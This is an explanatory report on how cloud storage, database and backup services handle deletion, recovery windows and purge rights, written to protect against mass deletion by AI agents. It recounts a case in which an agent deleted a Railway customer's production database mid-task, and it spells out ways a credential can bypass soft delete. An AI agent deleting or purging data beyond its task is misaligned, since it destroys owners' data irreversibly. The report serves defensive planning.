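# Soft Delete and Recovery Windows as Protection Against Mass Deletion by AI Agents

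## What is deferred deletion, and why does an agent's speed matter?

Deferred deletion means that a storage service hides data when it receives a delete command and destroys it only later. Until then, someone can restore it. Many cloud storage services, backup products and office programs work this way, largely because people delete things by mistake and want them back. Deferred deletion can also protect against mistakes by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and calling software tools, often without approval of each step. If an agent mistakenly deletes a company's live data, deferred deletion may determine whether the company can recover it.

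When a program sends a storage service a command to delete a disk, the service may erase the data at once or keep it recoverable for a time, and the command may look the same in both cases. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, used to handle deletions both ways. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume (a disk in Railway's cloud) from the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent directly by a program ran at once and offered no way to undo it. An AI agent deleted a customer's production database, the one its live business ran on, by sending the command directly. Railway eventually recovered the data, and it has since given program-sent deletions the same 48 hours.

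Microsoft's Azure Backup service can behave similarly to Railway. In some regions where Microsoft is still rolling out stricter rules, customers can turn off the deletion delay. Even then, the web portal keeps deleted backups for a time, but older versions of the API permanently delete them right away.

That interface is an API (application programming interface), which lets programs, including agents, send commands to a service without using its web pages. Web pages can slow people down; Railway's dashboard, for example, asks for confirmation before it deletes a project. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API simply ran a command once a program had identified itself and sent it. Customers' automated scripts had always relied on this behavior.

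A program identifies itself with a token, a stored credential that lets it act with a set of permissions. The token is a string of characters, often kept in a file, and generally works for whoever holds it. Each permission allows a particular kind of action. On Google Cloud, which rents out storage and computing, a person needs the storage.buckets.update permission to change how long a bucket (a named container for files) keeps deleted files, according to *Set and manage soft delete policies*. A Railway token can cover everything in a customer's account, a single workspace or a single project. An agent with an account-wide token can reach all of the customer's projects, however small its task.

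### Three states, four transitions

An item under deferred deletion is always in one of three states. It is live while people and programs can use it normally. A soft delete hides the item and marks it for later destruction, so that someone can still restore it. A purge is the final destruction, after which the customer cannot get the item back. The recovery window is the time between the soft delete and the automatic purge. Four transitions connect the states:

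| Transition | From | To | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Live | Soft-deleted | A person or program with permission to delete |
| Undelete | Soft-deleted | Live | A person or program with permission to restore |
| Expiry | Soft-deleted | Purged | The end of the recovery window |
| Early purge | Soft-deleted | Purged | A person or program with permission to purge |

Google's *Soft delete*, a design guideline for programmers who build APIs, follows this model closely. Under the guideline, a delete command only marks the item, which should then carry the time of its deletion and the time it will be purged. Ordinary listings leave the item out, but a program can still retrieve it by name. A service may purge deleted items automatically after a period such as 30 days, let users set an expiry time, or keep the items indefinitely, as long as its documentation makes clear when they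 disappear.

Google calls the early purge "Expunge" and added guidance on it in April 2026. A service that follows the guideline must require a separate permission for it, so a token that allows deletion does not automatically allow expunging. But Expunge also works on live items, so a program with that permission can purge them immediately, with no recovery window.

### What a window is worth

Services that advertise soft delete can give very different protection, depending mostly on how long the recovery window lasts, what it covers, who can purge data early and who can change the settings.

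Recovery windows vary in length. Railway allows 48 hours. Google Cloud keeps deleted storage objects for seven days unless the customer picks another period, up to 90 days. Microsoft defaults to 90 days for Azure Key Vault, a service that stores passwords and encryption keys, which it says gives users enough time to notice an accidental deletion and respond. That is the right way to judge a window's length, because the window starts when the data is deleted, and an owner who finds out on day eight is too late to use a seven-day window.

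A program can ruin a file by overwriting it, without deleting it. Microsoft's soft delete for blobs (the files and other objects in its Azure cloud storage) covers most overwrites and keeps the earlier contents for as long as it keeps a deleted blob. It does not cover changes to a blob's metadata, the descriptive labels attached to it. It also cannot restore blobs after someone deletes the whole storage account, so a recovery window for individual files gives little protection against an agent that has permission to delete the account.

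The providers differ on whether customers can purge deleted data before the recovery window ends. Google Cloud doesn't allow this for soft-deleted storage objects, which customers can only list or restore. In Key Vault, anyone with the purge permission can destroy a deleted vault immediately, unless the customer has turned on an optional lock. Google Cloud's seven-day window may therefore protect data better than Key Vault's 90-day window if the credential that did the deleting can also purge.

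The retention settings deserve as much scrutiny as the purge command. In Google Cloud and Microsoft's blob storage, a new retention period applies only to objects deleted after the change, so nobody can shorten the wait for data that is already soft-deleted. But a program can first set Google Cloud's retention period to zero, which turns soft delete off, wait up to 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and then delete objects permanently. Key Vault prevents this because customers set the period when they create the vault and cannot change it or disable soft delete afterwards.

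Permission to purge data early and permission to change the settings that keep deleted data are both purge rights, and an agent needs only one of them to defeat a recovery window. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a public draft from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations manage data protection centrally and prevent servers and clients from changing their own protection settings. An agent that works through an application's token is a client in this sense, so the advice applies to it.

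### Other ways of getting data back

A familiar example of soft delete is the trash folder in an email program. According to *Data Integrity*, a Google chapter on how the company guards against data loss, Gmail users can recover messages they deleted less than 30 days ago. Google often adds another layer of protection, so that after a user empties the trash and can no longer access the messages, authorised support staff can still undelete them for a while.

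People easily mistake other protections for soft delete, and may then have nothing to restore after a deletion. Version history, for example, keeps earlier states of an item, so a writer who spoils today's draft can go back to yesterday's, but it often doesn't protect against deletion. Google found it useful for repairing some kinds of corrupted data but not for most accidental deletions, because some systems delete the history along with the item. In Microsoft's blob storage, by contrast, deleting a blob while version history is on turns its current contents into a previous version, which stays until someone deletes that too.

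A snapshot records a whole disk, database or file system as it stood at one moment, like the restore point a home computer makes before a software update. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a snapshot as a space-saving record that holds only the differences from the original data, and warn that it will often be unusable if the original is unavailable. But in their glossary they define snapshots as full copies. An owner therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether a snapshot would survive the deletion of the disk it came from.

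A backup is a copy that someone makes periodically on separate storage, such as family photographs copied to an external drive every Sunday. It can survive the loss of the original if whoever deletes the original cannot also reach the copy. A backup lacks anything added since it was made, whereas an undelete normally returns an item as it was when it was deleted. Google's practical test for a backup is whether the owner can load it back into the application that needs it. Replication, the continuous copying of data to several places, is no substitute for a backup because a mistaken delete spreads to every replica, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

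Immutable storage is the strictest option because it prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting data before a fixed date.

These protections can overlap. A backup can itself be soft-deleted, and a service can put a time lock on its trash. For each of them, as for a recovery window, it matters what the credential that deletes the original can do to the copy.

### What speed changes

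Abdelwahab writes that agents on Railway move faster and take more turns than people, and that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no measurements, and he has an interest in the matter because he is writing for a company about its own incident. His claim about speed needs little further evidence, though, because the agent took nine seconds to carry out the deletion at PocketOS, the Railway customer in the case above.

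When a person clears out a shared drive by hand, the work is slow enough that a colleague may notice folders vanishing and call, or the person may have second thoughts halfway through. A deletion that takes nine seconds leaves no time for either. An approval step or a token that does not permit deletion can still block the command before it runs. But if the agent works without approval and already has permission to delete, the only protection left is a way to reverse the deletion afterwards.

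Machines deleted data at this pace long before language models did, and soft delete is partly a response to that older problem. Google reports that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion-related code, especially for large batch jobs, in systems they did not know well. With an agent, nobody needs to have written the destructive command beforehand. A colleague can read a programmer's script before it runs, but an agent can decide to delete something in the middle of another task, as the one at Railway did, and send the command immediately.

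An agent's speed does not shorten the recovery window. If the window is seven days, the owner has practically the whole week to undelete, whether the deletion took nine seconds or an hour. An agent that can delete quickly but has no right to purge therefore leaves the owner about as much time to recover the data as an employee who deletes it by mistake.

A recovery window gives little protection against an agent that has permission to purge. In Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*, deleting a vault takes one short command and purging it takes another. Microsoft argues that requiring two operations reduces the risk of accidental or malicious loss. That is plausible for a person, who has to find the deleted vault, choose to purge it, and perhaps wonder why. An agent can issue both commands within seconds, leaving only that long to recover the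 vault instead of 90 days.

An agent could also purge a vault without intending any harm. A deleted vault's name stays reserved, so an agent that deletes a vault to rebuild it under the same name will get an error. Purging the old vault frees the name. It is unclear how often agents reason this way, but each step is an ordinary, documented operation.

The two-step design becomes useful again when different parties control the two steps. Microsoft suggests restricting the purge permission to a separate, trusted role, so that permanent deletion requires two parties to agree. If an agent has only the delete permission, its purge commands fail no matter how quickly it sends them, and the owner still has the 90 days to recover the data.

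## What happens to deleted data in cloud storage, databases and office files?

A delete command can leave a file recoverable for years on one service and destroy a database along with its automated backups on another. The outcome depends on the product, its settings, and often on whether someone set up the storage on a web page or from a command line, the text interface that agents usually use.

### Amazon S3, step by step

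Amazon S3 stores objects (in effect, files) for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its main protection against deletion is versioning, which keeps a history of each object and gives every version its own ID. Versioning is off unless the bucket's owner turns it on. Without versioning, a delete command permanently removes the object, according to AWS's *DeleteObject*. When versioning is on, the same command adds a delete marker and leaves the data in place.

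AWS's *Working with delete markers* defines a delete marker as a placeholder that has the object's name and its own version ID, but no data. The marker becomes the current version, so a program that requests the file gets the usual "404 Not Found" error. Ordinary listings also omit the file, and only a listing of versions shows what remains. An owner who doesn't know this could easily mistake a recoverable file for a lost one.

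Suppose the owner of a versioned bucket saves photo.gif on Monday and replaces it on Tuesday. Call Monday's picture version 1 and Tuesday's version 2, although real IDs are long strings of characters. An agent then sends three commands:

| Step | Command | What the bucket holds afterwards | What an ordinary request returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 2 |
| 1 | Delete photo.gif | Versions 1 and 2, and a delete marker | 404 error |
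| 2 | Delete photo.gif, giving the marker's ID | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 2 |
| 3 | Delete photo.gif, giving version 2's ID | Version 1 | Version 1 |

Step 1 is reversible because both pictures are still in the bucket, and step 2 reverses it by removing the marker. Step 3 deletes Tuesday's picture itself. S3 adds no marker and keeps no hidden copy, so nobody can recover it. Monday's picture survives only because the owner happened to save the file twice.

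AWS's *Managing delete markers* describes undeleting an object by deleting its delete marker, which takes the same command as permanently deleting a version of the file, but with a different ID. An agent that restores files this way therefore needs permission to delete specific versions, and if it mixed up the two IDs, it would destroy the file it meant to restore. Copying the old version back under the same name is safer because it deletes nothing.

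A short program can destroy a file and all its versions, and AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* includes one in Python. The program deletes every version of any object whose name begins with the name it is given, so running it on photo.gif would also destroy every version of photo.gif.bak.

S3 versioning has no built-in recovery window. Old versions stay until someone deletes them or a lifecycle rule removes them automatically after a set time. A rule that expires current versions only adds delete markers, but a rule for noncurrent versions deletes data permanently. If a rule removes noncurrent versions after 30 days, a deleted file can be recovered for about 30 days.

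An object saved while S3 versioning is suspended gets the version ID "null", and a plain delete permanently removes that version. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that S3 also inserts a delete marker, so the bucket looks as it would after a recoverable deletion. The owner has to check whether an older version of the object exists.

### Azure and Google storage

Microsoft and Google instead keep deleted data for a fixed period. In Azure, the owner sets a recovery window of one to 365 days for deleted blobs, and Microsoft recommends at least seven. Deleting a soft-deleted blob again doesn't change its expiry date, so an agent that repeats the command does no further harm. Microsoft offers no way to purge a blob early while soft delete is on.

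Soft delete does not protect against all writes. If an agent overwrites a file in Azure's archive tier (cheap storage for rarely read data), the old contents are lost. They are also lost when an agent changes individual pages of a page blob, the type of blob behind some virtual machine disks. In accounts that organise blobs in real folders, soft delete covers deletions but not overwrites.

Uploading a replacement for a deleted file can also destroy the recoverable copy. Without versioning, uploading a new blob over a soft-deleted one keeps the old contents only if both are the same type. If the types differ, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data under that name. An agent that has deleted a file should therefore undelete it before uploading a replacement.

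Azure stores blobs in containers, which sit in a storage account. Soft delete for blobs doesn't help when someone deletes the whole container. Protecting against that requires a separate setting. According to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*, this setting keeps deleted containers for seven days by default and can restore them only whole and under their original names. The owner can't restore a deleted container if someone has since created a new one with the same name. An agent that recreates a deleted container under its old name, as with the vault in the earlier example, would therefore block the recovery.

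Neither setting covers deletion of the storage account itself. Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account* describes a procedure in the Azure portal that works "in some cases" within 14 days of the deletion. It fails if someone has created a new account with the same name. Because recovery isn't guaranteed, owners should treat it as a last resort.

Soft delete in Google Cloud Storage has a similar gap, since it covers buckets and the objects in them but not the project that contains them. Google advises customers to put a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or to keep backups of critical data in another project.

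Mistakes made while restoring data are easier to undo on Google Cloud than on Azure. When someone undeletes an object, Google makes a new live copy and keeps the soft-deleted one until its recovery window ends, so the owner can repeat a botched restore. If the restored copy replaces a live object with the same name, Google soft-deletes the replaced object. Restoring a whole bucket can take two steps. A bucket restored through the API or the command line comes back without live objects, and the owner must then restore those separately. An owner who sees the empty bucket might wrongly conclude that the restore failed.

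### Encryption keys and passwords

Companies often encrypt the data they store, and an agent can make that data unreadable by deleting the encryption key. Deleting one key can therefore do as much damage as deleting thousands of files.

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) has the strictest delay of the services here. Customers must schedule a key's deletion seven to 30 days ahead, with a default of 30. According to AWS, anyone with the right permission can cancel during that time, but the key can't be used while deletion is pending.

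This helps with detection, because programs that need the key start to fail while the key can still be recovered. The owner can also set an alarm that goes off when someone tries to use the key. But many AWS services encrypt data with a separate data key and use the KMS key only to unlock that data key. Such a service can keep running until it next needs the KMS key, which might not happen before the waiting period ends.

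Deleting a key pair carries a further danger. The private key, which decrypts messages, stays in KMS, but anybody may hold a copy of the public key outside AWS. People with a copy get no notice of the scheduled deletion and can go on using it to encrypt messages that nobody will be able to read once the private key is gone.

AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and tokens, also has a default recovery window of 30 days and a minimum of seven. But a program can skip the window by adding the ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery option to the delete command. AWS's *DeleteSecret* lists one permission for the command, with or without the option. A credential that can delete a secret can therefore also delete it permanently, unless an administrator has added restrictions.

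The recovery window also covers only whole secrets, not individual versions of them. Secrets Manager may hold several versions of a password, each with labels that mark its role. If a program removes all the labels from a version, the service can delete that version in the background with no recovery window.

Purging in Azure Key Vault needs its own permission, which generally only the owner of the Azure subscription or someone with the "Key Vault Purge Operator" role has. Customers can shorten the 90-day window to as little as seven days when they create a vault.

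Recovering a deleted vault doesn't necessarily get an application running again. Azure deletes the vault's role assignments, which determine who may use it, along with the vault, and Microsoft warns that recovery doesn't restore them. The owner must recreate them before programs that relied on them can use the passwords and keys inside.

### Databases

Amazon RDS runs customers' databases on servers called DB instances. It has no soft delete for instances, so recovery depends on which copies survive the deletion.

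A final snapshot is the best of these copies because it captures the database just before deletion and never expires. RDS takes one by default, but a program can skip it with the SkipFinalSnapshot option. RDS also makes automated backups while the instance is running. When a program deletes the instance through the API, RDS removes these backups immediately afterwards unless the program sets an option to keep them. Manual snapshots remain, as do automated backups replicated to another AWS region.

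The sample request in AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* skips the final snapshot and doesn't include the setting to keep automated backups. If an agent copied the sample and changed only the database name, the owner would have only manual snapshots and copies in other regions, if any existed.

RDS can delete an instance with the status "failed" only if SkipFinalSnapshot is on, which means it takes no final snapshot. An agent trying to repair a database may well encounter that status, and deleting the instance to start again would then be unusually risky.

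If the owner does keep the automated backups, they last for the retention period that applied when the instance was deleted. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, this can be up to 35 days. The default is seven days for an instance created on the web page, but only one day for an instance created through the API or command line. Someone can delete the retained backups before the period ends. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly recommends taking a final snapshot even when the owner keeps the automated backups.

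An owner with no copies left can contact AWS support, which may be able to recover an instance for up to six days after the deletion request, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. AWS does not guarantee recovery, and owners cannot test this option in advance.

Snowflake, which hosts large databases for analysis, offers something closer to soft delete. Its Time Travel feature keeps earlier states of a table after any change, so it covers mistaken edits as well as deletions. A customer can restore a deleted table with the command UNDROP, or query a table as it stood just before a particular command ran. The second option suits agent mistakes well, since the owner can often find the damaging command in a log.

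Snowflake's default recovery window is only one day. Standard Edition customers can't extend it, while Enterprise Edition customers can choose up to 90 days for permanent tables, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. If an agent deletes a whole database, Snowflake applies the database's window to everything in it, including tables that were given a longer one. A table with a 90-day window in a database with a one-day window can then be recovered for one day.

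When Time Travel ends, Snowflake moves the data from permanent tables into Fail-safe for another seven days. Customers cannot access it there and must ask Snowflake's support team to recover it, which may take several hours to several days. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* describes this as a best-effort service and a last resort. With the default settings, a permanent table deleted on Friday evening is easy to restore until Saturday evening and possibly recoverable for another week.

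Other database services have comparable recovery windows. Soft delete in Azure Cosmos DB lasts one day by default, and administrators can set it to anything up to 30 days, though Microsoft also allows an explicit purge before the window ends. Google's BigQuery has a seven-day fail-safe period after its time travel window. According to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*, customers must complete the recovery, not just start it, within those seven days.

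### The settings side by side

The table gives the settings in the vendors' documentation as of October 2026, except for the Azure container row, which comes from a 2024 copy of Microsoft's page. Vendors change their defaults, and a customer's settings may differ.

| Service | On by default? | Default window | Shortest and longest setting | Early purge? | Overwrites covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
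| Amazon S3 versioning | No | No time limit | Lifecycle rules can set a limit | Yes, by the bucket owner, version by version | Yes |
| Azure blobs | Only for accounts created in the portal | 7 days | 1 to 365 days | No | Mostly |
| Azure containers | Only for accounts created in the portal | 7 days | 1 to 365 days | None documented | No |
| Google Cloud Storage | Yes | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 to turn it off | No | Yes |
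| Azure Key Vault | Yes | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Yes, by the subscription owner or a purge operator, unless the lock is on | No, deletions only |
| AWS KMS | Yes, mandatory | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | No | Not applicable |
| AWS Secrets Manager | Yes | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Yes, by anyone who may delete the secret | No, deletions only |
| Amazon RDS automated backups, after deletion of the instance | No, when deleting through the API | 1 or 7 days, if kept | 0 to 35 days | Yes, by anyone who may delete backups | Yes, by restoring to an earlier time |
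| Snowflake Time Travel | Yes | 1 day | 0 to 1 day (Standard) or 0 to 90 days (Enterprise) | No purge command, but a shorter setting can end it early | Yes |
| Snowflake Fail-safe | Yes, for permanent tables | 7 days | Fixed | None documented | Yes |

### Protections that exist only on screen

Several of these defaults depend on how the storage was created. Azure turns on soft delete for blobs in storage accounts created through the web portal. For accounts created with PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool, it stays off until someone enables it, Microsoft notes. Container soft delete has been on by default for accounts created in the portal since Microsoft (2021) announced its general release.

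Similarly, RDS turns on deletion protection by default only for instances that someone creates in the web console. This setting prevents an instance from being deleted.

If a company lets an agent set up storage from the command line and the agent accepts the defaults, it may create an Azure account without soft delete or a database without deletion protection. The company might not find out until months later, when a different agent deletes something. It can avoid this by specifying the settings in the templates that agents and programs use to create storage.

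Some web pages, like Railway's dashboard, also require a confirmation that the API does not. A person must type "permanently delete" to delete a version permanently on S3's web page, and "delete me" on RDS's. Secrets Manager's web page always applies a recovery window of at least seven days, so AWS directs customers who want to delete a secret immediately to the command line.

The most familiar protection of this kind is the desktop recycle bin. Windows and macOS normally move a file there when someone deletes it by clicking on it, but the usual command-line instructions, "rm" on macOS and Linux and "del" on Windows, bypass the bin. Agents that work on a person's laptop mostly use such commands, so after an accident the owner will probably not find the files in the bin.

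Office files stored online can often be recovered after deletion. When a file is deleted from a computer folder that synchronises with OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, OneDrive moves the online copy to its own recycle bin. SharePoint, where organisations keep shared documents, has two bins. A file that a user removes from the first goes to the second, which an administrator can open. Both bins share one recovery window that starts with the original deletion, so emptying the first bin doesn't extend it.

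Microsoft's Exchange mail system works in much the same way. When a user empties the Deleted Items folder, the messages go to a hidden folder, and the user can still recover them for a period the administrator controls.

Recovery in Google Drive depends more on the exact command. A person who deletes a file on the website sends it to the trash. The delete command in Drive's API skips the trash and destroys the file, so a program has to mark the file as trashed instead to keep it recoverable. When an agent is told to tidy up a folder, its choice of command could therefore determine whether the owner can restore the files.

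## How do backup products delay the deletion of backups?

A backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete both the backup and the original, and many credentials allow that. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* describes how ransomware gangs get into a backup administrator's account, turn off soft delete, delete the backups and the store that held them, and then encrypt the company's live data. They need only one account because traditional backup systems let the backup administrator destroy anything.

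An agent can do the same damage without bad intentions. If it runs with a backup administrator's permissions and decides during a clean-up that some old backups are clutter, its delete command looks like a legitimate one. In an early description of Azure Backup, Microsoft argued that backup products should keep backups for a minimum period even when a properly logged-in user asks to delete them.

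The first suggestion in *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is to block every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary of the guidance also lists milder options, including soft delete by default and a delay combined with an alert. It adds that soft delete requires regular monitoring, since the data stays recoverable only for a limited time. Some current products delay a deletion and others refuse it, and this affects which backups the owner still has afterwards.

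### Azure Backup, from deletion to expiry

Azure Backup stores copies of customers' servers, databases and files in vaults, which are separate from the Key Vault that holds passwords. Each protected server or database has a backup item in the vault. The item contains recovery points, which are dated copies that the owner can restore from.

Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup* describes how to delete one item. In the web portal, a person opens the item and selects "Stop backup", then "Delete Backup Data". Azure stops making new backups and moves the item to the soft-deleted state, where the portal marks it in red and shows how many days remain. During that time, Azure keeps recovery points even after their ordinary expiry dates.

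Azure's recovery window is 14 days unless the customer chooses a longer one, up to 180 days. If an agent deletes a server's backups on 1 March, Azure purges them on 15 March under the default setting and on 28 August under the longest. The window in force at the time of the deletion applies, so nobody can shorten it afterwards.

Undeleting the item brings back all its recovery points, but backups don't restart until someone selects "Resume backup". An owner who forgets this step may not notice that new backups are missing until the next accident. Resuming also deletes expired recovery points, so an owner who needs one should restore from it first.

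The owner can instead start backing up the same server to a different vault while the old item is soft-deleted. For some kinds of data, including SQL Server databases on Azure virtual machines, this can prevent an undelete, because Azure groups these backup items in containers and won't undelete a container that is registered to another vault. The old backups stay in the original vault and expire on schedule.

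An agent can also delete backups without sending a delete command. If it shortens the retention period in an Azure backup policy from a year to a week, Azure will remove nearly a year's worth of recovery points, but soft delete also covers these. Azure marks them as soft-deleted, which can take up to 24 hours, and the owner can recover them by lengthening the retention period again.

### The always-on setting

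A vault's soft delete setting can be disabled, enabled or always-on, according to Microsoft's *About enhanced soft delete for Azure Backup*. The default for new vaults is enabled. Disabling soft delete immediately purges everything already soft-deleted, so a person or program with permission to change the setting can end the recovery window for past deletions as well as future ones. Once a vault is set to always-on, no one can change the setting.

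Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of whether always-on soft delete also fixes the retention period. According to its training material, nobody can shorten the period afterwards. According to its product documentation, the period can be changed at any time, with no exception given for always-on vaults. Even if it can be changed, the minimum is 14 days and a new period applies only to later deletions, so an agent could cut a 90-day period to 14 days before deleting anything, but not to zero. An owner who depends on a longer period should check on a test vault whether it can be shortened.

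### What "secure by default" enforces

Microsoft is gradually making soft delete compulsory under the name "secure by default". In June 2025 the change was in limited preview only in East Asia, according to Microsoft's *Secure by Default with Azure Backup (Preview)*. By May 2026 it was fully released for one type of vault in five regions: West Central US, East US 2, North Europe, East Asia and Australia East.

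That type is the Recovery Services vault, which holds backups of virtual machines, among other things. Enforcement for these vaults is still in preview in every other public region. Azure also has a newer type, called the Backup vault, for data such as disks and blobs. Enforcement for Backup vaults is in preview in three regions and absent elsewhere.

| Vault type and region | Can a customer turn off soft delete in the portal? | Can a program turn it off through an older API version? |
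|---|---|---|
| Recovery Services vault, in the five fully released regions | No | No |
| Recovery Services vault, in all other public regions | No | Yes |
| Backup vault, in Australia East, East Asia and West Central US | No | Yes |
| Backup vault, in all other regions | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most for agents. In the preview regions, Microsoft enforces the rule in the portal, in version 7.5.0 or later of its PowerShell module, and in version 2.75.0 or later of its command-line tool. For programs that call the API directly, enforcement starts with API version 2024-09-30-preview for Recovery Services vaults and 2025-09-01 for Backup vaults. An agent using an older version can still turn off soft delete and destroy backups immediately.

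A program that calls Azure's API specifies a version in each request. An agent that copied a request from a script written in 2023 could therefore get the old behaviour without knowing that the version mattered. Microsoft describes secure by default as providing "guaranteed recovery", but for now that is true only of Recovery Services vaults in five regions. Elsewhere, always-on should guarantee recovery, though Microsoft lists SQL database backups as an exception.

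Secure by default also applies soft delete to whole vaults. Before deleting a vault, the customer must stop its backups and soft-delete everything in it. Azure then keeps the vault for the same recovery window as its contents. Unlike with a blob container, an agent doesn't block recovery by creating a new vault under the old name, because Azure Backup allows several soft-deleted vaults to share a name.

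To recover a deleted vault, the owner undeletes the vault first and then each backup item separately. Azure doesn't restore the vault's managed identities (the accounts it uses to reach other services) or its private network connections, so the owner has to set these up again. If the owner encrypts the vault with its own key, it must also apply a different key or identity and then switch back. None of these steps is difficult, but a company that discovers the deletion on day 13 would have to complete them quickly.

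### Backups that Azure's window doesn't fully cover

Azure's protection against policy changes does not cover log recovery points for SQL Server and SAP HANA databases. These logs record changes between full backups and let an owner restore a database to a chosen minute. If an agent shortens the policy's retention period and Azure removes the logs, the owner can still restore a surviving full backup but may lose changes made after it.

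Soft delete has larger gaps for operational backups, which Azure keeps close to the original data for fast recovery instead of copying them to a vault. It doesn't cover operational backups of blobs or Azure file shares. It covers disk backups and the snapshots that Azure uses to restore virtual machines quickly, but Microsoft warns that people can access and delete these directly before the recovery window ends. An agent with permission to delete snapshots may therefore be able to permanently delete them without touching the vault.

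### Amazon, Google and Veeam

Amazon's closest equivalent is the Recycle Bin, which holds deleted machine images (the templates from which customers start servers) and deleted snapshots of EBS volumes (Amazon's virtual disks). It keeps nothing until the customer writes a retention rule. A rule can cover everything of one type in a region, or only items with certain tags (labels the customer attaches). AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* gives a retention range of one to 365 days for snapshots and images. According to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), the bin can also hold whole volumes since November 2025, but for seven days at most.

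If no rule matches an item, deleting it is permanent, and AWS says even its support staff can't recover a deleted image. If a rule does match, nobody can manually delete the item from the bin, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. Customers can also lock a region-wide rule so that changing it requires a wait of seven to 30 days. AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule* advises making this delay longer than the company takes to discover and deal with a break-in.

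AWS sends the usual "deleteVolume" event only after a volume is permanently deleted from the bin, not when the volume enters it. An owner whose alarm relies on that event would therefore learn of the deletion too late to reverse it.

AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, has no general soft delete. AWS's *Backup deletion* explains how to delete recovery points by hand and mentions no way to undo it. The Recycle Bin can keep snapshots and images that AWS Backup deletes if its rules cover them, but it doesn't accept database backups. For firmer protection, the customer can lock the vault, and AWS Backup then won't delete a backup until its retention period ends.

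Google Cloud's backup vault also blocks deletion for a minimum retention period, which the customer sets at between one day and 99 years. During that period, nobody can delete the backup, including Google Cloud's own staff. A backup deleted after that is "no longer available for restore", according to Google Cloud.

This protection runs from when Google makes the backup, while a recovery window runs from when someone deletes it. Suppose a company makes a backup every day, keeps each one for 30 days and sets the minimum to three days. If an agent tries to delete all the backups on Google Cloud, it permanently destroys about 27 of them, and the three newest survive. On Azure, with soft delete on, it hides all 30, but the owner can recover them for 14 days.

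If the owner doesn't notice the deletion for three weeks, Google's approach works better. Azure has purged everything by then, but the three newest Google backups remain unless the agent deleted them after their minimum retention period passed. These backups may be of little use, though, if the agent had been corrupting the data for a week before the deletion.

Google customers can avoid losing older backups by having the vault enforce the backup plan's full 30 days. They have to choose this when they create the vault, and it isn't the default. Google's sample template for creating a vault leaves this setting out and sets the minimum to 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. Google Cloud notes that raising the minimum later protects only backups made after the change.

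Cloud Connect, a product from the backup software company Veeam, stores a customer's backups with an outside service provider. Veeam's *Insider Protection* says the provider can keep deleted backups for a set number of days. When someone deletes a backup, the software moves the files to a "recycle bin" folder on the provider's side. It checks the folder every 20 minutes and removes files whose time is up, according to Veeam's *How Insider Protection Works*. Because the provider controls the setting, an agent with only the customer's credentials shouldn't be able to turn it off.

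| Product | Response to a delete command | Length of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Backup, with soft delete on | Delays the deletion | 14 to 180 days from the deletion |
| AWS Recycle Bin, with a matching rule | Delays the deletion | 1 to 365 days from the deletion (snapshots and images) or 1 to 7 days (volumes) |
| AWS Backup, unlocked vault | Deletes at once, unless the Recycle Bin catches the item | None of its own |
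| AWS Backup, locked vault | Refuses | Until the backup's retention period ends |
| Google Cloud backup vault | Refuses during the minimum period, then deletes at once | 1 day to 99 years from the backup's creation |
| Veeam Cloud Connect, with insider protection on | Delays the deletion | The number of days the provider sets |

### When backups disappear with the original

In a cascade deletion, a service that deletes an item also deletes the items that belong to it, such as backups. For example, when a program deletes an Amazon RDS instance, RDS by default also deletes the instance's automated backups. The command names only the instance, so an agent may not know that it is also deleting the backups.

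Backups like these last only as long as their parent. Suppose a hosting company keeps 30 days of backups for each disk but treats them as part of the disk, and customers can undelete a disk for 48 hours. The owner may believe they have 30 days of protection. If an agent deletes the disk on Friday evening, the disk and every backup are gone by Sunday evening. Without the 48-hour window, they would be gone on Friday.

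Deleting backups along with the original is a design fault because people need a backup most when the original no longer exists. Leftover backups do cost money, and a customer who deletes a database on purpose may want every copy gone. AWS Backup also has to check periodically for images that no longer belong to any recovery point. But a service could delete leftover backups after a few weeks, which would give the owner time to object.

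Other services can keep backups after the original resource is deleted. AWS's *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* confirms that a snapshot of an EBS volume still works after someone deletes the volume. Google's Cloud SQL database service lets customers keep an instance's backups after deleting the instance, and stores them with the project instead. AWS Backup won't delete a vault until it is empty, which AWS's *Delete a backup vault* describes as a guard against mass deletion. This prevents a single command from deleting a vault and all its backups, but an agent can still empty an unlocked vault first.

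An item in a recycle bin can also become unrecoverable if something it depends on expires first. A machine image in Amazon's bin, for example, needs its snapshots to work. If the bin keeps images for 30 days but snapshots for only seven, an image deleted along with its snapshots can't be restored after the seventh day, even though it stays in the bin for another 23. AWS therefore advises keeping snapshots at least as long as the images that use them.

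Every AWS backup vault belongs to a customer's account. If the customer closes that account and doesn't reopen it within 90 days, AWS deletes the vault's contents, even if the vault is locked.

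## What happened when agents deleted live data?

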